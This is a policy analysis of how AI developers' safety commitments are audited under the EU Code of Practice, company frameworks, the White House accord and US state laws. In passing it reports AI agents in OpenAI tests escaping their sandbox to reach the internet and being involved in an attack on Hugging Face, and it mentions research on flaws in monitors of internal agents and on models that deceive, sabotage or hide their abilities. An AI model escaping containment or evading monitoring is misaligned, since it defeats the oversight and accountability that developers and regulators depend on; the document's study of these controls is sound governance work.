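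The chapter's scope helps explain the omission. It covers AI models, not the systems that companies build around them, and a misuse filter usually belongs to the system. Under the recitals, signatories should still consider that system where it affects the mitigations, and interpret every measure in light of its purpose. The AI Office could therefore reasonably insist that a mitigation missing from one surface does not "work as planned", but the text does not specify which surfaces a developer should test or how often.

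For example, biological weapons filters were off for eleven months on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. A strict six-month cycle would have required at least one update of the model report in that time, but an update based on existing documents could have repeated the claim that the filters were in place. Outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic told the AI Office about traffic on these platforms, because the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit because it reduces public scrutiny.

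The yearly adherence assessment does little to close the gap. The Code does not require the assessment to use software, an outside reviewer or any minimum amount of evidence, so a legal team could complete it by interviewing managers. Under Measure 1.4, the company gives the AI Office its framework and any updates, but no measure requires it to submit the assessment unless the AI Office asks.

Incident reports come too late to help with undiscovered failures. A signatory must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. Under such a rule, the five days for Anthropic's January 2026 test incident would not have begun until August, when the company discovered the incident.

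One security control has a fixed interval. Under Appendix 4.3, signatories must authorise every person and program with access to unreleased weights, and check those authorisations at least every six months. Software can run this check by comparing current accounts with an approved list. The interval is not absolute, because signatories may replace the control with another that achieves the same aim.

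### What changed during drafting

Earlier drafts of the Code attached key performance indicators, which are measurable signs of success, to its measures. The final version of the chapter has none, although Article 56 of the AI Act allows codes to include them where appropriate. Their removal makes automated auditing harder, because an indicator such as "the share of traffic that the filter reads" could have gone straight into a control register. Many of the final measures instead require what is "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a person has to judge each case.

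The chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition does not specifically explain why the indicators were removed. It describes several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, along with "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. A likely reason appears in the recitals, which describe the best methods for making these models safe as an open question and encourage developers to use a different method if it is more efficient and at least as safe. Fixed indicators might have tied companies to tests that newer models soon made useless. This argument is stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities than for checks of whether a filter is switched on, which will remain useful however models develop.

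The Code also seems to have merged some of the detailed duties. An older version of METR's example framework, apparently based on an earlier draft of the Code, has separate headings for forecasting, exploratory research and open-ended attack exercises. The final Code includes open-ended testing in its general measure on evaluations and keeps forecasting mainly as a duty to estimate when models will reach higher levels of risk.

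### Trigger points at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the framework that the Code requires. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 28 May to explain how the company's practices fit new legal requirements. The company still uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks.

The document states that OpenAI "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations". Trigger points may include the release of an updated model, or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The document does not specify an amount of compute or a date, or explain why OpenAI chose these events. The Code requires a description and justification of the trigger points, so the unredacted version for the AI Office should contain more detail. An auditor could not tell from the public version alone whether OpenAI had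 missed a check.

OpenAI's wording on model reports also differs from the Code's. The company commits to decide every six months whether a report on its most capable models needs an update, while the Code requires the update unless an exception applies. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception omits that qualifier and also refers to changes in propensities and affordances. These differences may matter little in practice, but they give the company more room to decide that no update is due.

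The framework applies to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. It is therefore uncertain whether its routine checks would have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Another sentence in the same document shows that general claims can be hard to audit. OpenAI's list of security measures includes "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing network traffic). OpenAI published this two days after agents in its tests had reached the internet through the package server, but the sentence may still have been accurate because the direct connection was closed. For a test to be able to prove the claim false, a control register would have needed a narrower version, such as "no sandbox can reach an outside address by any route".

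Anthropic's published trigger points were more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code with version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods, and fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. Anthropic has since replaced that version and now also has a Frontier Compliance Framework. It describes the framework as its compliance document for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", without naming the Code in the announcement.

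METR's example framework, which METR wrote for a hypothetical developer and does not present as a recommendation, is more detailed than either company's list. The developer runs lighter evaluations at each doubling of effective compute and after each stage of later training. It also runs them before giving new teams access, adding tools or using the model for significant internal work, and when the model shows new abilities on standard tests. If effective compute grew sixteenfold, METR's rule would require four checks for that growth alone. Anthropic's old rule would have required two, though more thorough ones, and OpenAI's public wording doesn't specify a number.

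Almost all of these trigger points follow changes in the model or in access to it. None specifically mentions a change to a safeguard, such as a relaxed filter threshold or a new classifier, although OpenAI's phrase about a changed risk profile could cover one. The Code would allow a signatory to add such a trigger, or to run a check every day, because its examples of trigger points include time.

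### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

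The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These models include Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. An auditor therefore has to know a model's release date as well as its developer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology,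 Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the requests about copyright and training data, but Arab48 wrote on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security measures from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Arab48 may have combined the two groups. It also stresses that a request for information does not establish a breach.

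These requests are the most direct way for the AI Office to look for implementation gaps. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and any further information needed to show a developer's compliance, and it can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. For instance, the office could ask for recent filter test results for each surface, then send its own test requests through a surface that has none. Public descriptions of the first requests do not show whether it asked for anything so specific.

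The office can also learn of gaps from people who work with the models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets employees and contractors report problems anonymously. The drafting chairs had recommended such a channel a year earlier. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect a breach of Articles 53 to 55. Members of the public cannot use the general complaints tool for these duties, so a user who finds that a filter is missing has no equivalent route.

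Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance may harm a company more than a fine. The risk of such an order would give companies a strong reason to keep dated test results for their safeguards.

The AI Office has limited capacity for technical checks. In 2025 the drafting chairs called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts now supports the office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Recurring test results in a common format would let a small staff compare developers without reading every report in full.

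The chairs also wanted the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether the Commission had begun a review. The chairs also recommended that the AI Office issue ongoing guidance on how to comply. This guidance could specify how often to test safeguards, and on which surfaces, without amending the Code.

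## Company safety frameworks and the White House accord: voluntary reviews

Developers began writing safety frameworks before any law required them, and a company can still promise more in its framework than the law requires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. Anthropic's framework sets out frequent reports and reviews, but none of them has to include a test of whether each safeguard is running. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, calls for an outside auditor to assess whether the companies' controls work. The accord sets no standard for that audit and no penalty for skipping it.

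### Anthropic's timetable

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes these recurring reviews:

| When | What | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Every three to six months | A public Risk Report on the company's models and their mitigations | Staff write it; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve it |
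| Every quarter | An update on staff reports of possible non-compliance | The board receives it |
| About once a year | A review of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures | An outside party |
| "Regularly" | A review of how the company is implementing the policy | Anthropic |

Each Risk Report describes the mitigations in place on a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and discusses how effective they are. Anthropic promises to keep to that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next Risk Report. This commitment directly addresses implementation gaps, but disclosure can be slow. If engineers switched off a filter the day after the coverage date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months, because that report could take up to 30 days to appear and the next up to six months more. New models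 prompt Anthropic to publish extra analyses between reports, but changes to safeguards do not.

Anthropic can report only the deviations it knows about. When it issued a Risk Report in February 2026, its biological weapons filters were off on its human feedback platforms, and they stayed off until April. The yearly outside review might not have caught this either, because the policy limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer would check that the Risk Report came out on time but would not have to test the filters.

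Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. The appendix covers automated monitoring after the fact, evaluations of that monitoring, and sandboxing during training and testing. The report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

The policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when two conditions hold. First, the report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request a review at other times. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic,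 and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

Some outside work has gone beyond reviewing documents. In March 2026, METR described how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was closer to an audit of a mitigation than the review of one section of the February Risk Report that METR published in May, but the policy sets no interval for repeating the exercise.

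### What Anthropic can change on its own

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, so an auditor covering that period would have to work with six texts, including the one in force in January.

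The February version made the largest change. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints included in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, counts this as abandoning a commitment to slow down or stop.

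Some of Anthropic's most audit-like plans are its least binding. The company aims to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It lists this among its plans for models that can automate research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits for such models to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that the company says are not hard commitments.

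Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic had built an automated attack system and compared the results with those of bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Such a system could test a filter every night, which would be a real advance, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

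### A missed deadline and a longer interval

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several failures to follow the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company judged that all the failures posed minimal risk.

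A program that compares dates would have caught the late evaluations the morning after the deadline. The missing techniques mattered more, because a weak evaluation can make a model look safer than it is. Software could have detected that they were missing only if someone had listed the required techniques in advance.

After missing the deadline, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the extra three days had produced better evaluations and that a short interval encouraged rushed work. Anthropic may well be right, but the change also means that a company can end a breach by relaxing its commitment, after which an audit against the new text would find full compliance. An audit record should therefore include changes to the commitments alongside the test results.

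Outsiders learned of these failures because Anthropic chose to publish them. Under the current policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company must investigate and document each report. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it can decide whether to tell the public.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI divides its commitments between two documents. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it decides every six months whether to update model reports. OpenAI says the older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires, so an auditor who used only the newer document could miss safeguards that OpenAI promises in the older one. OpenAI expects to keep revising the newer framework as models, evaluations and laws change.

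Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the EU's Code of Practice, so each must carry out the Code's yearly adherence assessment, whatever it has committed to in its own framework.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

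The study also calculated a peer ceiling by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80 and 0 while another scored 0 and 60. Their averages would be 40 and 30, but the peer ceiling would be 70. For the real frameworks it was 54 per cent, three times the median:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
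| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, mainly mitigations | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

A company could greatly improve its framework by copying its competitors' existing commitments. The largest gap is in governance, where AI companies can borrow methods from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. Even a framework that combined the best commitments from every company would leave out almost half of the benchmark's requirements.

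All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a developer will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a developer might accept no more than a one in 100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. Most frameworks instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Software can confirm that a biology filter blocks 95 of 100 known attacks, but without a risk tolerance nobody can judge whether that is enough.

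Stelling and colleagues measured what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic had the highest score in the same year that its filters were off on the feedback platforms. A company with good safeguards and a short policy would score badly. The criteria also give more weight to whether a commitment exists than to how good it is. The scoring involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of the study's researchers. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

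### Why software needs precise promises

Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. No observation could contradict such a promise, so a program cannot check it and it can't become an entry in a control register. For example, a company that says it "may consider" a pause and then doesn't pause has kept its word.

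Anthropic comes closer to a testable claim when it promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first classifiers for blocking attacks. A program could run the old and new filters on the same attacks and compare the results. Anthropic would have to keep a working copy of the old filter, and someone would have to choose the attacks and decide how large a difference counts. The test would also need many attacks, because a drop from 95% blocked to 93% could easily be due to chance over 100 attacks but almost certainly not over 10,000.

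The study proposes writing each commitment as a pair of thresholds, so that when a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. For example, once a model correctly answers 60 per cent of a set of expert biology questions, its filter must scan all traffic and block at least 95 per cent of known attacks. Software can track both figures, but people still have to justify the numbers.

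An AI model could judge whether the company had kept a vaguer promise, but the company could reasonably dispute that judgment. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the technology is uncertain. That uncertainty is a fair reason for not committing in advance to a response to an unfamiliar danger, but it doesn't justify leaving out which surfaces have a filter today.

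### Internal audit

An internal audit team could turn general commitments into tests without publishing sensitive details. Companies have used internal audit since the 1930s, and it is now standard in listed firms and banks. A head of audit proposes a plan based on the organisation's largest risks, and the board approves it. Gomez and colleagues consider what an AI developer's audit team should examine, who should staff it, how often it should work and what it should have access to.

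They divide the possible scope into three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | How soon the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals and the reliability of filters | Quickly, as attacks and models change | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and protection of the weights | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and how staff raise problems | Slowest | Low |

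Auditing a biology filter involves two of these levels. Testing whether it withstands new attacks is model-level work, while checking that it is connected on every surface is closer to system-level work. Auditing all three levels costs the most, but it can reveal failures that an audit of one level would miss, such as a board approving releases based on incomplete logs.

A company can build its own audit team, hire an outside firm, or appoint an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. Audits can range from yearly to continuous, with rapid reviews after an event. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between yearly audits.

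Auditors can be given only policies and organisation charts, or also system documents, then interviews and incident records, and finally logs and code. More technical access gives better evidence but increases the risk of a leak. A company can limit that risk by granting access in tiers, limiting how long it lasts, or having auditors work in a controlled environment from which they cannot remove data.

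These choices constrain one another. Continuous auditing requires access to technical systems, because a nightly check can't rely on interviews. Those systems are sensitive, which favours an internal team, but outsiders find such a team less convincing. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture of internal leadership and outside specialists. This is a sensible compromise, but they based it on auditing standards and reasoning from other industries and did not test it at an AI developer.

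### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". As National Law Review describes it, the accord has four layers:

- The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining unintended access to computer systems.
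- An internal team determines whether the controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the internal and external reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord addresses whether the safeguards work in practice, which the EU's adherence assessment can leave open. It covers training as well as deployment, so the test environments behind the summer's incidents should fall within its scope. But it doesn't mention automation, set a review interval, or require anyone to compare the controls with the model reports.

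By early December the companies had agreed on dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced these milestones after a meeting on 3 December:

| Deadline | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
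| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Under these deadlines, the auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They could use that month to draw up a control register from the company's existing documents. The standards are internal, so a control that passes at one company might fail at another.

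### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in September. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic's reports already run to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

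Embedded evaluators could make up for a weakness of automated audits, which check only the surfaces on a list. An evaluator who attends meetings and talks to engineers may hear about a surface that nobody listed.

Reviewers may be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence.

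Results from an audit of safeguards should be easier to publish. A report that a filter ran on all twelve of a company's surfaces would be of little use to competitors. Publishing a failed test could lead attackers to an unprotected surface, so the company would have reason to delay publishing that result until it had fixed the fault, but not indefinitely.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary pledges to proposals for legislation. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the measures Amodei wants the law to require include embedded evaluators and independent testing and auditing. Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders can't verify the delay, since they never saw the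 original schedule and won't see the day training starts. An embedded evaluator could verify it by checking both dates.

### Whether public promises can bind a company

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that voluntary commitments can adapt to new technology faster than detailed regulation. Under the accord, companies can choose specialist auditors without waiting for the government to license them. An audit may find a flaw before it causes harm, and if harm does occur, the audit record could help a court distinguish negligence from an accident.

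Voluntary promises can also have legal consequences once they are public. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could act against companies that break them. False statements to investors also carry legal risk. Anthropic mentioned its training delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and for that reason even Tech Trenches accepts that some delay took place.

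The difficulty is proving that a promise is false. The accord requires "robust" controls but, as the Cato Institute itself points out, doesn't specify who decides what is robust. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that claimed its filter covered all traffic when its logs showed gaps. Such enforcement therefore works best against companies that make precise promises, which gives others a reason to stay vague.

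National Law Review also notes that the accord sets no testing methods and no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, who may depend on the companies for payment. The accord doesn't name a supervising agency, impose penalties or require publication of the results. Trump called it "morally binding". A new developer could decline to sign. The Cato Institute worries that, without defined limits, the government could punish companies arbitrarily.

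The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". National Law Review suggests legislators could set minimum standards for auditors, testing, reporting and repairs, and leave the technical details to companies and evaluators. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due in early February 2027, shortly after the companies' last deadline.

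## American state laws and Australia's planned standards

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The state can seek fines from those that don't, whereas the White House accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. In November 2026, after the Medicare incident, Australia announced plans for its own rules. None of these measures is known to require automated checks between yearly audits, but some affect whether a developer would want to run such checks.

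### The shared template

The California and Illinois laws cover "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers' frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which both laws define as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

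The main duties appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called:

| Duty of a large developer | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2028 |
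| Review the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened |
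| Hire an independent auditor | No duty | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York is the third state in this group, but its RAISE Act adds no new kind of check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing a core template and names the independent audit as the most notable feature that Illinois added. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also traces many of the Illinois duties to the two earlier laws.

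### What SB 53 makes checkable

A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including applying mitigations, reviewing whether they are adequate before a release or extensive internal use, and using third parties to assess how effective they are. The law sets no minimum for any of the ten topics, so a developer must explain its approach to outside testing but can decide how much to commission. Once the framework is public, the developer must "implement" and "comply with" it, so its legal duties under the framework are only as precise as the commitments it wrote.

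Software could check some of the duties from outside the company. A program could save a copy of each published framework every day and flag any change that still has no published justification after 30 days. A person would then have to decide whether the change was material.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, SB 53 requires it to publish a transparency report. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps the developer took under its framework. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 doesn't require a description of every mitigation. Giving outsiders access to a model doesn't count as a release if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where the biological weapons filters were off for eleven months, probably fall under that exception.

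The rule on false statements is more useful for finding implementation gaps. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

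Suppose a developer writes that its biology filter covers all traffic, but an engineer has missed one surface. If the claim appears only in the model report, the developer can argue that it believed the claim and had good reason to. If the developer promised the filter in its framework, the state can also seek a penalty for failing to comply with the framework, and the statute has no good-faith exception for that. This gives developers a reason to keep specific promises out of their frameworks. A control register should therefore record which document each claim comes from.

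The incident rules would rarely reveal such a gap. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A missing filter alone is not an incident. Even the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites reporting by Politico.

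An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law omits it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state must therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

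### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first release the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires additional safeguards.

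Some of those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It interprets the framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

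The two sides disagreed about what the framework promised and what the model could do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks without help.

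OpenAI's position on autonomy is hard to reconcile with its caution on hacking. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but applied the label because it couldn't rule this out. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The system card also describes "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons" by the model in hacking exercises. That doesn't prove the Midas Project right, because the framework may set a much higher standard for autonomy.

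OpenAI used the system card to explain its interpretation of the framework instead of issuing a new version. SB 53 required nothing more if the explanation only clarified the old text, but if it materially changed the commitment, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework and justify the change. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling or penalty was known as of December 2026.

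A control register might have exposed the disagreement before the release, though an automated audit could not have settled it. One entry could have read "if a model is High in cybersecurity, these safeguards are running before release". Under the Midas Project's reading, a program would have marked that entry as failed on release day. Under OpenAI's reading, the entry also needed a condition about autonomy, with a test and a threshold for passing it. Someone would have had to choose between the two versions while OpenAI could still change the framework or delay the model.

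### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first major case over the 2026 incidents relies on laws older and broader than SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. News accounts say the complaint alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and they do not mention a claim under SB 53.

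California's lawsuit against OpenAI centres on an alleged gap between the company's safety promises and its practice. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's claim that OpenAI assured the public that its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

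The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct. Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. For a developer that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a filter missing from six surfaces for a month might be one violation or many.

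The case also shows how hard it is for a state to get evidence afterwards. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. By November the state was complaining that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's account, as quoted by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the law required developers to keep dated test results in an agreed format, the two sides would have less to argue about.

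### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

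The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on framework duties, which requires the developer to implement its framework and forbids materially false statements about having done so. If the framework or the model report describes a biology filter, the auditor therefore has grounds to ask whether the filter is running. This audit provision comes closer than any other in these state laws to requiring an outsider to look for implementation gaps.

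The auditor's report must contain:

- a conclusion on whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them, and the lead auditor's signature.

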